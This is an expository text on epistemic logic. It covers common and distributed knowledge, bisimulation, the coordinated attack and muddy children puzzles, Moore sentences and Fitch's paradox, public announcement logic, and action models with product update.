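Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several things we might mean by saying that a group G knows φ. "Everyone knows φ", written E_G φ, is the conjunction of K_a φ for every agent a in G. Repeating the operator gives E_G² φ = E_G E_G φ, "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and in general E_G^(k+1) φ = E_G E_G^k φ. Common knowledge is all of these at once:

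C_G φ = E_G φ ∧ E_G² φ ∧ E_G³ φ ∧ …

A group G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_G φ, if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ. Each notion can be read in terms of arrows.

| Formula | True at w exactly when φ is true at |
|---|---|
| E_G φ | the end of every arrow from w that belongs to a member of G |
| E_G^k φ | the end of every path of k such arrows |
| C_G φ | the end of every finite path of such arrows, however long |
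| D_G φ | every world that all members of G consider possible at w |

A path can follow a different agent's arrow at each step. Common knowledge needs its own symbol because the truth of C_G φ can depend on worlds any number of arrows away. A formula built only from basic facts, "not", "and" and K operators nests the K operators to some finite depth n, so its truth can't depend on worlds more than n arrows away.

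In the card game, both cards are red, so Ann and Bob both know that at least one card is red. But Ann also considers rw possible, where Bob's card is white, and in rw Bob considers ww possible. These two arrows lead to a world with no red card, so Ann does not know that Bob knows that there is a red card, and E_G² fails even though E_G holds. A remark that both players hear could remove ww and make it common knowledge that there is a red card.

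Paths from rr reach all four worlds, so the players have common knowledge only of what is true in every deal, for example that each player knows their own card's colour. At rr, neither player alone knows that both cards are red, but they have distributed knowledge of it because rr is the only world that both consider possible.

When knowledge implies truth, C_G φ implies E_G^k φ for every k, E_G^{k+1} φ implies E_G^k φ, and E_G φ implies D_G φ. Halpern and Moses point out that these levels of group knowledge coincide for computers that share one memory and know only what it contains. In a network where each computer has its own memory, the levels are distinct, and protocols often have to move a fact from one level to another. For example, if several computers are each waiting for another to finish, they may have distributed knowledge that the system is stuck before any one of them knows it.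 An algorithm that detects the deadlock gives at least one computer that knowledge.

### When two models carry the same information

Two quite different models can represent exactly the same beliefs. Suppose a coin lies heads up under a cup, and neither agent a nor agent b can see it. The obvious model has two worlds, h for heads and t for tails. Both agents have arrows from each world to itself and to the other.

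Now suppose a machine has also given each agent a slip of paper with a 0 or a 1, which only that agent can see. Everyone knows that the digits match exactly when the coin shows heads. This model needs four worlds, 00, 11, 01 and 10, with a's digit first. The coin shows heads at 00 and 11 and tails at the other two. Agent a, who sees only the first digit, cannot tell 00 from 01 or 10 from 11. Agent b cannot tell 00 from 10 or 01 from 11. The only basic fact in the language is "the coin shows heads", so formulas cannot mention the digits.

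We can pair 00 and 11 with h, and 01 and 10 with t. This pairing is a bisimulation, meaning that it satisfies three conditions for every pair of worlds w and w′ that it links:

- The same basic facts are true at w and w′.
- If an agent has an arrow from w to some world v, it also has one from w′ to some world v′ that the pairing links to v.
- If an agent has an arrow from w′ to some world v′, it also has one from w to some world v that the pairing links to v′.

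At 00, for example, a has arrows to 00 and 01, one heads world and one tails world. These match a's arrows from h to h and t. The same holds for b and for the other three worlds.

If a bisimulation links two worlds, every formula built with K operators has the same truth value at both, however deeply the operators are nested. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, and the only nontrivial case is K_a φ. Suppose w and w′ are linked and K_a φ is true at w, and let v′ be any world a considers possible at w′. By the third condition, a considers some world v possible at w that is linked to v′. Then φ is true at v, so by the induction hypothesis it is also true at v′. Hence K_a φ is true at w′, and the second condition gives the converse. Linked worlds also agree on common knowledge, because each path from one has a matching path from the other.

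Bisimilar models agree on what each agent thinks, including about the others, but they can differ on distributed knowledge, which is what the agents would know if they pooled their information. At 00, the only world both agents consider possible is 00, so they have distributed knowledge that the coin shows heads, and they could find this out by comparing slips. At h, both agents consider t possible, so pooling what they know would not tell them which side the coin shows.

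The converse also holds for finite models. If no bisimulation links two worlds, some formula built with K operators is true at one and false at the other. Worlds x and y of the train example have the same basic facts, but agent a has an arrow from y to z, where the train is running, and none from x to any such world. The formula B_a p, which has depth 1, distinguishes x from y. Other pairs match for many steps before they differ, and can be distinguished only by a correspondingly deep formula.

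### Messages that may be lost

In the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from earlier work on operating systems, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. General A wants to propose an attack at dawn, but can reach General B only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. On this night, every message gets through.

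Let p be "General A has proposed an attack at dawn", and suppose each general replies to every message that arrives. The model has one world for each number of messages delivered, plus a world called "none" in which A proposes nothing.

| World | Worlds A considers possible there | Worlds B considers possible there | Highest level of "everyone knows p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none, 0 | p is false |
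| 0 | 0, 1 | none, 0 | no level |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | E_G p |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | E_G² p |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | E_G³ p |

After one delivery B knows p, but A cannot tell whether the message arrived, so A does not know that B knows p. When B's reply arrives, A learns that B knows p, but B cannot tell whether the reply arrived. Each delivery moves the actual world one arrow further from "none" and adds exactly one level of nested knowledge. However many messages arrive, a finite path of arrows still leads back to "none", so p never becomes common knowledge.

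After 17 deliveries, no formula of depth 17 or less distinguishes the generals' situation from one in which p is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses nevertheless prove that no number of messages is enough for an attack if the generals require a guarantee that they attack together or not at all. With no messages delivered, B knows nothing of the plan, so there is no joint attack. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals always attack together, the other general must then attack even if the message did not arrive. The last message therefore makes no difference, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

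Even with reliable messengers, the generals would face the same problem if they were unsure exactly when messages arrive. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so everyone must gain this knowledge at the same moment. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) illustrates this with two people whose watches may not be perfectly synchronised. Since people can never be certain that they learn something at exactly the same moment, it seems that nothing new ever becomes common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* calls this a paradox, because everyday coordination appears to require common knowledge.

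In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses argue that only strong forms of coordination require common knowledge. Common knowledge corresponds to absolutely simultaneous action, which many applications don't need. Weaker versions, in which everyone comes to know something eventually or within a fixed time, are often attainable. Agents in the real system may also be able to act safely on a simplified model in which common knowledge does arise.

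Others doubt that the generals need common knowledge at all. In the dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman imagines them telling their king that they did not fight because they had exchanged only 17 messages, an explanation Lederman finds absurd. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 makes the question precise. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, presents a simplified version. A coin toss decides which of two games Row and Column play. In both games, action A always yields 0. In the good game, B gives each player 1 if both choose it, but gives a player −2 if the other chooses A. In the bad game, B always yields −2. Only Row sees the toss. If it selects the good game, their computers send confirmations back and forth until one gets lost, which happens to each message with the same small probability. Each player then learns how many messages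 their own computer sent.

If Column's computer has sent nothing, the bad game is more likely than a lost first message, so Column should choose A. If Row's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. Row should therefore expect Column to choose A with probability greater than one half, which makes B the worse choice for Row. The same reasoning applies to Column after one message, to Row after two, and so on, so both players choose A after any number of messages.

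Many people take this as evidence that coordination needs common knowledge. Lederman instead suggests that the theory makes the wrong prediction because it assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge. The result also depends on unrealistic details. If the exchange is certain to stop after a fixed number of messages, the players can rationally choose B. They can also do so after finitely many messages if each level requires only a sufficiently high probability instead of certainty.

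### Does anyone have common knowledge?

The generals could avoid their difficulty by meeting, since Halpern and Moses count being present together at an event as one of the basic ways a group gains common knowledge. Some philosophers and psychologists have objected that nobody could have common knowledge, because it involves infinitely many pieces of knowledge and minds are finite. This objection is weak, because a finite mind can know infinitely many things. Lederman points out that a person can know, for every number n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns. Stalnaker argues that knowledge at every level is easier to represent than knowledge that stops at the sixth level. He has a point in possible-worlds models, where one world is enough to make p common knowledge, while the generals need a long chain of worlds. Lederman replies that leaving possibilities open need not burden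 a mind, because people leave open countless possibilities for the number of stars without thinking about them.

Lederman's paper *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), which shares its title with the dissertation, gives a more serious argument. Roman and Columba, two ideal reasoners, are on a game show and can see each other's faces. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another. If the new mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast is not taller, loses $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, so it seems completely out in the open that it is taller than 100 cm. Lederman calls this public information and argues that it is still not common knowledge.

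Lederman assumes that people's impressions of height vary by 3 per cent, roughly what experiments on perception find. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that if it looks 291 cm tall to her, then for all she knows it looks about 282 cm tall to him. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks about 282 cm tall to Roman. After 37 such steps the height is about 97 cm. One more step takes us from how tall the mast looks to how tall it might be, so Roman and Columba lack the 38th level of knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. In a Kripke model, this is a path of 38 arrows to a world where the mast is shorter than 100 cm.

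The argument resembles Williamson's tree, but it relies on people's ignorance of each other's minds, not of their own. Lederman constructs a model in which all the premises hold and, whenever either player knows something, they know that they know it. Defending the KK principle therefore does not answer the argument.

The same reasoning applies to colour, shape and sound. Roman might look slightly greyer and lumpier to Columba than he is, and after enough steps he might look like a rock. Since rocks know nothing, it would follow that Roman and Columba have no common knowledge of anything. But the premises about perception must be public, which is why Lederman has the hosts teach them to the players. Real people rarely, if ever, have such information in common, and Lederman accepts that the argument does not show that people never have common knowledge. Lederman still thinks we should take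 that hypothesis seriously, and explains how people could coordinate without common knowledge. Roman can expect Columba to press her button because, in his experience, people tend to do their part when the best outcome for everyone is obvious, just as they avoid walking into each other on the street.

According to *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (Sbardolini, 2024), Immerman resists the argument by rejecting its premise about perception, on the grounds that people sometimes know that things could not appear any other way to someone else. Sbardolini thinks this reply is too narrow, because a different argument reaches a similar conclusion without that premise. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule cannot have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to something. Yet such people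 could apparently disagree in public. Sbardolini proposes that ideally rational people have common knowledge, because they are not ignorant of each other's minds, and that ordinary people do not. This saves the theories that use common knowledge, but Sbardolini accepts that they then make no predictions about how ordinary people behave.

*Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning* (Thomason 2021) compares the sailboat argument to the sorites paradox, in which many negligible steps lead to an absurd result. Thomason argues that a similar chain would prove that the mast looks every height at once to a single person. The comparison is not quite fair, because Lederman concludes only that a short mast remains possible under 38 layers of ignorance, not that it looks short to anyone. Thomason also considers a version without any gradual quantity. Two people each receive a whole number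 and learn that the numbers are consecutive. Someone with a 3 must allow that the other has a 4 and therefore allows for a 5, and so on. The two people therefore never have common knowledge of any upper limit.

The stronger part of Thomason's reply is the argument that people form common beliefs by default, for a particular purpose, and keep them unless something seems abnormal. Someone who emails an accountant normally assumes the message arrived. If a large fine depends on it, the sender stops assuming this and asks for confirmation. Two friends looking at a boat can disregard remote possibilities, but the generals cannot because so much is at stake. This explains how ordinary people could have common belief, but it does not refute Lederman's claim about common knowledge.

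Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge in the iterated sense, and use another notion, from David Lewis, to explain what makes the height of the mast public. Lewis starts from a shared situation, such as an unobstructed view of the stage and of each other. Everyone in it has reason to believe that it holds and that the others have reason to believe so too. The situation also gives each of them reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and they share standards of reasoning. It follows that each has reason to believe this about the mast, reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on. This conclusion is only about their reasons, not about what they actually think.

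These reasons are compatible with the 38-step path, because someone can have good reason to believe something without being able to rule out that it is false. Roman has reason to believe that if the mast were 291 cm tall, Columba would have reason to think it might be even shorter. But he has no reason to believe that it is 291 cm tall, so the chain never starts. The account assumes that the shared situation gives the players these reasons, which a sceptic could question. But it explains why the height seems public without requiring anyone to read another person's mind.

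De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people infer unlimited levels of mutual belief from public events, as the definition of common knowledge would suggest. Participants read stories in which, for example, two neighbours see a car crash together, or one learns of it without the other knowing. When the event was public, participants were on average 87.7 per cent confident that the characters believed it had happened, and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 per cent confident that they held beliefs with two, four and six levels of embedding. For public events, 63.3 per cent of participants agreed that beliefs of any depth were justified, compared with 23.3 per cent when only one character knew what the other knew. People therefore tend to infer deep mutual belief from a public event, but not reliably. The experiment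 measured what readers attribute to witnesses, not whether the witnesses really have common knowledge.

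## What changes when something is announced to everyone?

A public announcement is a true statement that everyone hears and that everyone sees everyone else hear. It deletes every world where the statement is false, as Ann's remark that her card is red did. Public announcement logic, the simplest dynamic epistemic logic, adds one operator to the language for these announcements. The formula [!φ]ψ means ψ is true after a public announcement of φ.

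### The truth clause

M, w ⊨ [!φ]ψ exactly when: if M, w ⊨ φ, then M|φ, w ⊨ ψ

M|φ is the model that the announcement leaves behind. It comes from M = (W, R, V) in three steps:

- Keep only the worlds where φ is true: W′ = {v in W : M, v ⊨ φ}.
- Keep every arrow that runs between two remaining worlds, and no others.
- Leave the basic facts at each remaining world as they were.

We evaluate φ at every world of the old model before deleting any worlds, and then evaluate ψ in the new model. The order matters when φ is about knowledge, because deleting worlds can change what the agents know.

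If φ is false at w, then w is not in the new model, and the clause makes [!φ]ψ true whatever ψ is. In effect, only true formulas can be announced. The dual ⟨!φ⟩ψ, short for ¬[!φ]¬ψ, means that φ is true now and ψ will be true after φ is announced. Plaza wrote it as φ + ψ.

The clause also assumes that everyone accepts the statement without question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes truthful and completely trusted announcements as unrealistic in many everyday situations. They suit puzzles and games with an honest referee.

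Deleting worlds preserves reflexivity, transitivity and the Euclidean property, because these conditions only require arrows between worlds that remain. An S5 model of knowledge therefore remains an S5 model. Seriality can fail, because the announcement may delete the only world that an agent considers possible. In the museum example, a truthful announcement that the museum is closed deletes v and leaves the actual world w without arrows. The agent then believes everything, including contradictions. One remedy is to allow an announcement only if every agent considers it possible beforehand, but this rules out the truthful announcement in the example.

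Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's announcements, which need not be true, require a different operation. It keeps all the worlds and deletes only the arrows to worlds where φ is false. The actual world stays in the model even if φ is false there, so the logic can also represent a lie that everyone believes. At worlds where φ is true, the two operations leave the agents with the same beliefs.

### Three muddy children

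The best-known example of a public announcement is a puzzle about three children, a, b and c. Only a and b have muddy foreheads. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks any child who knows whether their own forehead is muddy to step forward, and nobody moves. When he asks again, a and b step forward. When he asks a third time, c steps forward too.

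A world in this puzzle is a list of three digits, one for each child in the order a, b, c, where 1 means muddy and 0 means clean. The actual world is 110. No child can tell apart two worlds that differ only in that child's own digit.

| Moment | Worlds that remain | Who knows their own state at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | nobody |
| After he speaks | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | nobody |
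| After nobody steps forward | 110, 101, 011, 111 | a and b |
| After a and b step forward | 110 | all three |

The father's remark is false only at 000, so it deletes that world and leaves seven.

Everyone sees that nobody steps forward, so this works like a public announcement that no child knows their own state. The announcement is false at three of the seven worlds, which are therefore removed. At 100, for example, child a sees two clean foreheads. Since 000 is already gone, a considers only 100 possible and knows their own forehead is muddy. The worlds 010 and 001 drop out in the same way.

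In the four-world model, child a could only confuse the actual world, 110, with 010, which is gone, so a knows that their forehead is muddy. The same goes for b. Child c still considers both 110 and 111 possible. So a and b step forward and c does not. Of the four worlds, this happens only at 110, since a and c would step forward at 101, b and c at 011, and nobody at 111. Child c now knows that their forehead is clean.

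The father tells the children something new about one another's knowledge, even though each of them could already see mud. Child a, who sees mud only on b, considers 010 possible, where only b is muddy. At 010, b would see two clean foreheads and would consider 000 possible, where nobody is muddy. So before the father speaks, a does not know that b knows that anyone is muddy. His remark deletes 000, which makes it common knowledge that somebody is muddy.

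If the father left out the remark and only asked his question, the children would learn nothing, however many times he asked. In the model with eight worlds, for each child, every world has a partner that differs only in that child's forehead, so no child knows their own state in any world. "Nobody steps forward" is therefore true in every world, so it deletes none of them.

The same reasoning works for any number of children. If k are muddy, then before the remark, "someone is muddy" stays true when prefixed with "everyone knows that" k − 1 times, but not k times. Each unanswered request deletes the remaining worlds with the fewest muddy children, and the muddy children step forward at the kth request.

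Van Eijck's *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* analyses a similar joke in the same way, but the joke works without a father's announcement. A barman asks three logicians whether they all want beer. The first says "I don't know", the second says "I don't know", and the third says "Yes". Each of them knows only their own wishes. Anyone who did not want beer would know that the answer was no, so the first reply cuts the eight worlds to four and the second cuts them to two. The first "I don't know" is already informative because the first logician would have known the answer in half of the worlds, whereas the children's ignorance becomes informative only once 000 is gone.

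### Announcements that make themselves false

Suppose that in the card game Ann says to Bob, "My card is red, and you don't know that it is" (r_a ∧ ¬K_b r_a). This is true at rr and rw and false at the two worlds where Ann's card is white, so announcing it deletes the same worlds as announcing "My card is red." Bob now knows that Ann's card is red, so Ann's sentence was true when she said it but is now false.

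This is a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed the absurdity of asserting "p is true, but I do not believe p". Ann's second-person version is not absurd. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) credits Hintikka with noticing in 1962 that the hearer can come to know the statement was true, even though stating it made it false. The formula [!φ]¬φ holds without contradiction because we evaluate φ first in the old model and then in the new one.

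The same thing happens when the children don't step forward. By standing still, they reveal that nobody knows whether their own forehead is muddy, which is true at 110 when they reveal it and false immediately afterwards. Kooi and van Ditmarsch (2006), in *The Secret of My Success*, call an announcement that becomes false in this way an unsuccessful update, and argue that such updates explain many philosophical puzzles.

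Conversely, a lie can become true by being announced. Suppose a train is running and a passenger has no opinion about whether it is. Someone falsely says, "Either your train is cancelled or you believe it is." The passenger is aware of having no such belief and concludes that the train is cancelled. That new belief makes the statement true. Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, calls this the self-fulfilling sentence and treats it as the counterpart of Moore's sentence.

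### Which statements stay true?

A formula φ is successful if [!φ]φ is valid, meaning that φ is still true after every truthful announcement of it. It is self-refuting if [!φ]¬φ is valid. Successful formulas are the ones that always become common knowledge when truthfully announced. Announcing φ leaves only the worlds where φ was true. If φ is successful, it is still true at all of them, so every path of arrows ends at a world where φ holds.

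All basic facts are successful, so [!p]p is valid. But it fails if we replace p with a Moore sentence, so [!φ]φ is not a law of this logic. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, a valid formula can stop being valid if we replace a basic fact with a more complicated statement.

Logicians know several classes of formulas that always succeed. The table gives the main ones for S5 knowledge, which *True Lies* (2016) also lists.

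| Class | Why the formulas stay true |
|---|---|
| Universal formulas, which contain only basic facts, their negations, "and", "or" and K | Deleting worlds doesn't change basic facts, and it can only remove exceptions to a claim of knowledge |
| C_G φ, where G contains all the agents | C_G φ already holds at every world that any path reaches, so the announcement deletes none of them |
| ¬K_a p, where p is a basic fact | At a world where p is false, a does not know p either, so the world that makes a ignorant of p survives |

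In the second class, the group with common knowledge must include all the agents. For example, "Bob knows that p is true and that Ann does not know it" is common knowledge in a group containing only Bob, but announcing it makes it false because Ann then learns that p is true.

The last row shows why a simple grammar of successful formulas is hard to find. Both p and ¬K_a p are successful, but joining them with "and" gives the Moore sentence. Negation doesn't preserve success either, since ¬p ∨ K_a p is universal, and therefore successful, but its negation is equivalent to the Moore sentence.

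Holliday and Icard found the source of all the failures for a single agent with positive and negative introspection. Any formula about such an agent is equivalent to one or more alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative states some basic facts, some things the agent knows and some things the agent considers possible, with no knowledge or possibility operator inside another. For example, p ∧ K̂_a q is a single alternative, which can be read as "The cat is indoors, and for all you know it is asleep." This stays true for most hearers after they hear it. But a hearer who knows that this cat sleeps only outdoors will conclude that it is awake, which makes the second half false.

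Holliday and Icard call an alternative Moorean if it can be true while the agent knows that its basic facts exclude something the alternative lists as possible, as in this situation. They prove that every unsuccessful formula about an introspective agent contains a Moorean alternative, however we list its alternatives. If a formula has none, the alternative that is true at the actual world stays true when it is announced or when fewer worlds are deleted. Announcing the whole formula deletes no more worlds than announcing that alternative, so the alternative stays true, and so does the whole formula. Self-refuting formulas meet a stricter condition: every alternative must produce this clash whenever it is true. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the paper's appendix gives exact ones.

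The Moorean part can be hard to see, as in one of Holliday and Icard's examples, (¬p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (p ∧ (K_a p ∨ K̂_a q)). Suppose the agent considers three worlds possible and the first is actual.

| World | p | q | The formula before the announcement | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (actual) | true | false | true, because the agent considers x possible, where q is true | false |
| v | false | false | true | true |
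| x | false | true | false | deleted |

Once x is deleted, the agent at u no longer considers q possible and, because of v, still does not know p. Each half of the formula is successful on its own. Announcing the right half alone would have deleted v too, and the agent would have learned p. So "or" does not preserve success either. Multiplying out the right half gives the cat sentence p ∧ K̂_a q as one of the alternatives.

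Other failures appear if the agent lacks negative introspection, as in Stalnaker's logic of knowledge. For example, a model might have two worlds, w1 where p is true and w2 where it is false. Each has an arrow to itself, and w1 also has one to w2. At w1, someone truthfully tells the agent, "You don't know whether p." This is false at w2, where the agent knows that p is false, so the announcement eliminates w2 and the agent learns p from being told of its ignorance. In S5, the sentence would be true at every world the agent considers possible, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

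Holliday and Icard also show that non-Moorean failures arise with several agents, where a complete description of the successful formulas is much harder to give. It is still possible in principle to check whether a given formula is successful. This problem is coNP-complete for one S5 agent, as hard as checking whether a formula of propositional logic is valid, and PSPACE-complete for several agents, which is probably harder.

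### Can every truth be known?

Moore sentences are also a problem for the philosophical claim that every truth can be known. The argument comes from the logician Frederic Fitch. Let K mean "somebody knows", and suppose that some truth p is unknown.

1. Then p ∧ ¬Kp is true.
2. If every truth can be known, it is possible that K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
3. But whoever knows p ∧ ¬Kp knows p, so Kp is true.
4. They also know ¬Kp, and knowledge implies truth, so ¬Kp is true as well.
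5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is impossible.

Anyone who holds that every truth can be known must therefore hold that every truth is already known, which hardly anyone accepts. The argument uses no introspection principle, so giving up the KK principle doesn't block it. Introspection does matter for belief. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, shows that an agent whose beliefs are merely consistent can believe a Moore sentence about itself, as long as the sentence is false. Positive introspection rules this out.

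An agent can, however, know that it is missing some truth. Suppose it knows that exactly one of p and q is true but not which. Then it knows "either p is true and I don't know it, or q is true and I don't know it", though it could never know either of those two statements on its own.

Dynamic epistemic logic makes "can" precise. A formula φ is learnable if, whenever it is true, there is some truthful announcement after which the agent knows φ. The question is then which formulas are learnable, instead of whether all truths are knowable. Every successful formula is learnable, because one can announce it, and so are some unsuccessful ones. In the example with u, v and x, announcing the formula itself makes it false at u, but after p is announced it is true and known. The cat sentence is not learnable, even though most people could know it, because no announcement can teach it to a hearer who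 knows that the cat sleeps only outdoors.

Knowing the Moore sentence is contradictory, so it is unknowable on any reading of "can", and this restatement does not save the original claim. It does suggest a weaker claim that a defender could hold, that every truth can come to be known to have been true. For example, after Ann speaks, Bob knows that what she said was true a moment ago. Fitch's argument does not apply to this weaker claim.

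For a single S5 agent, Holliday and Icard prove that the formulas that can never be known are exactly those that eventually become false if someone keeps announcing them. When such a formula is true, the agent considers some world possible where it is false, so every truthful announcement deletes at least one world. Yamada's paper on repeated announcements proves that for each such formula, a fixed number of repetitions is enough to make it false in every model, however large.

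Arbitrary public announcement logic adds an operator that means "after some truthful announcement", so a formula can state that something is learnable. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Logics for Knowability*, compare it with LK, a logic designed for knowability. With a single agent, both can express exactly what public announcement logic can, so any question about what the agent could learn reduces to one about what it knows now. With several agents, LK can express more than public announcement logic. With three or more agents, LK is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is valid.

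## How does an action model represent an event that agents see differently?

An action model is a graph of possible events. Its arrows show, for each event, what each agent thinks may be happening. Modellers need such graphs when agents learn different things from the same event, because a public announcement deletes worlds for everyone at once.

In the card game, Ann has told Bob that her card is red, so only rr and rw remain. Ann cannot tell them apart, but Bob can. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's continuation, Bob then steps out, leaving his card face down on the table. When he returns, he cannot tell whether Ann has looked at it.

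To represent a look, the new model needs two copies of rr, one where Ann has looked and one where she has not. With only one copy, Ann's arrows determine both what she knows and what Bob thinks she knows. Deleting her arrows between rr and rw would correctly make her know Bob's card. But at rr Bob considers only rr possible, so he would also know that she knows it, whereas in the story he is unsure.

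The action models of Baltag and colleagues provide a general way to make such copies. The same kind of graph can represent Bob's earlier uncertainty about the deal and his current uncertainty about whether a look took place.

### The action model and the product update

Formally, an action model is a triple A = (E, Q, pre):

- E is a finite, non-empty set of possible events.
- Q gives each agent a a relation Q_a between events. The pair (e, f) belongs to Q_a when agent a, if e happens, considers it possible that f is happening.
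- pre gives each event e a formula pre(e), its precondition, which must be true for e to happen.

The pair (A, e) is the action model A with event e marked as the one that really happens, just as an epistemic state is a model with one world marked. A precondition can be any formula, including one about what agents know. An event that can happen in any world has the precondition ⊤, a formula that is always true.

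*A Logic for Suspicious Players* (Baltag 2002) describes an event by its precondition, its appearance to each agent, and its effect on the basic facts. The triple above omits this effect because remarks and glances don't change the basic facts. Versions of the logic for events that do change them include it.

The product update combines a Kripke model M = (W, R, V) with an action model A to give a new Kripke model M ⊗ A = (W′, R′, V′):

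- **Worlds.** W′ contains every pair (w, e) such that pre(e) is true at w in M.
- **Arrows.** Agent a has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when a has one from w to v in M and one from e to f in A.
- **Facts.** A basic fact is true at (w, e) exactly when it was true at w.

If w was the actual world and e is the event that happened, then (w, e) is the new actual world. The formula [A, e]φ means that φ is true after e, and its truth clause resembles the one for announcements:

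M, w ⊨ [A, e]φ exactly when: if M, w ⊨ pre(e), then M ⊗ A, (w, e) ⊨ φ

The rule for worlds makes one copy of the old model for each event and removes from each copy the worlds where its event could not have happened. The rule for arrows treats an agent's uncertainty about the world and its uncertainty about the event as independent, so an agent confuses two outcomes only if it could confuse both the worlds they came from and the two events. Baltag calls this multiplying independent uncertainties.

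### Did Ann look?

Three things may have happened while Bob was out of the room.

| Event | Precondition | Events Ann considers possible | Events Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *red*: Ann looks and sees a red card | r_b | *red* | *red*, *white*, *none* |
| *white*: Ann looks and sees a white card | ¬r_b | *white* | *red*, *white*, *none* |
| *none*: Ann does not look | ⊤ | *none* | *red*, *white*, *none* |

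Two worlds and three events make six pairs. Ann cannot see a white card at rr or a red one at rw, so removing (rr, *white*) and (rw, *red*) leaves four worlds.

| New world | Worlds Ann considers possible there | Worlds Bob considers possible there |
|---|---|---|
| (rr, *red*) | (rr, *red*) | (rr, *red*), (rr, *none*) |
| (rr, *none*) | (rr, *none*), (rw, *none*) | (rr, *red*), (rr, *none*) |
| (rw, *white*) | (rw, *white*) | (rw, *white*), (rw, *none*) |
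| (rw, *none*) | (rr, *none*), (rw, *none*) | (rw, *white*), (rw, *none*) |

Ann's arrows from rr lead to rr and rw, and her only arrow from *red* leads back to *red*. Combining them gives arrows from (rr, *red*) to (rr, *red*) and (rw, *red*), but (rw, *red*) is not in the model. At (rr, *red*) she therefore considers only (rr, *red*) possible, so she knows that Bob's card is red.

Suppose Ann did not look, so the actual world is (rr, *none*). Bob still knows that both cards are red, because they are red in both worlds he considers possible. Before he left the room, he also knew that Ann did not know his card. He no longer knows whether she does, because K_a r_b is true at (rr, *red*) and false at (rr, *none*). These two worlds contain the same basic facts and differ only in their arrows.

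Ann knows that Bob has this doubt. At (rr, *none*) she considers (rr, *none*) and (rw, *none*) possible, and from each of them Bob has an arrow to a world where she has looked. Bob's state of mind is the same if she did look, because his arrows from (rr, *red*) lead to the same two worlds as his arrows from (rr, *none*).

### Four ways to announce something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses action models to distinguish several ways agent a can learn that p is true. Suppose there are two worlds, w where p is true and v where p is false. The actual world is w, but at first neither agent a nor agent b can tell the two worlds apart. In the table, e → f means that the agent considers event f possible when event e happens.

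| Announcement of p | Events and preconditions | Agent a's arrows | Agent b's arrows | New worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | e: p | e → e | e → e | (w, e) |
| Completely private, to a | e: p; f: ⊤ | e → e, f → f | e → f, f → f | (w, e), (w, f), (v, f) |
| Semi-private, to a | e: p; f: ¬p | e → e, f → f | e → e, e → f, f → e, f → f | (w, e), (v, f) |
| Misleading private, to a | g: p; e: ¬p; f: ⊤ | g → g, e → e, f → f | g → e, e → f, f → f | (w, g), (v, e), (w, f), (v, f) |

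The event that really happens is g in the misleading announcement and e in the others.

For a public announcement of p, the product update keeps exactly the worlds where p is true and all the arrows between them, so it has the same effect as deleting the other worlds. Afterwards p is common knowledge. Public announcement logic is therefore a special case of the logic of action models.

Suppose agent a receives a completely private announcement by reading a coded message in a secret place and then destroying it. Agent b considers only f possible, the event in which nobody learns anything. Afterwards a believes p, while b is still undecided about p and wrongly believes that a is too. The resulting model is the three-world model of the cancelled train.

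A semi-private announcement is like agent b watching agent a open an envelope that both know contains the answer to whether p is true. Agent a learns that p is true, and it becomes common knowledge between them that a knows whether p is true and b does not. The card peek adds a third event, *none*, which leaves Bob unsure whether Ann learned anything.

The misleading announcement tells a that p is true while b believes that a has secretly learned the opposite. For example, someone might let b find a forged copy of a's letter. To find what b believes at the actual world (w, g), we follow b's arrow from g to e and b's arrows from w to w and v. The pair (w, e) does not exist, because e requires p to be false, so b considers only (v, e) possible. Three of b's resulting beliefs are false:

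- b believes that p is false, because it is false at v.
- b believes that a believes p is false, because a's only arrow from (v, e) leads back to (v, e).
- b believes that a thinks b is still undecided, because b's arrows from (v, e) lead to (w, f) and (v, f). In fact a knows that b believes p is false.

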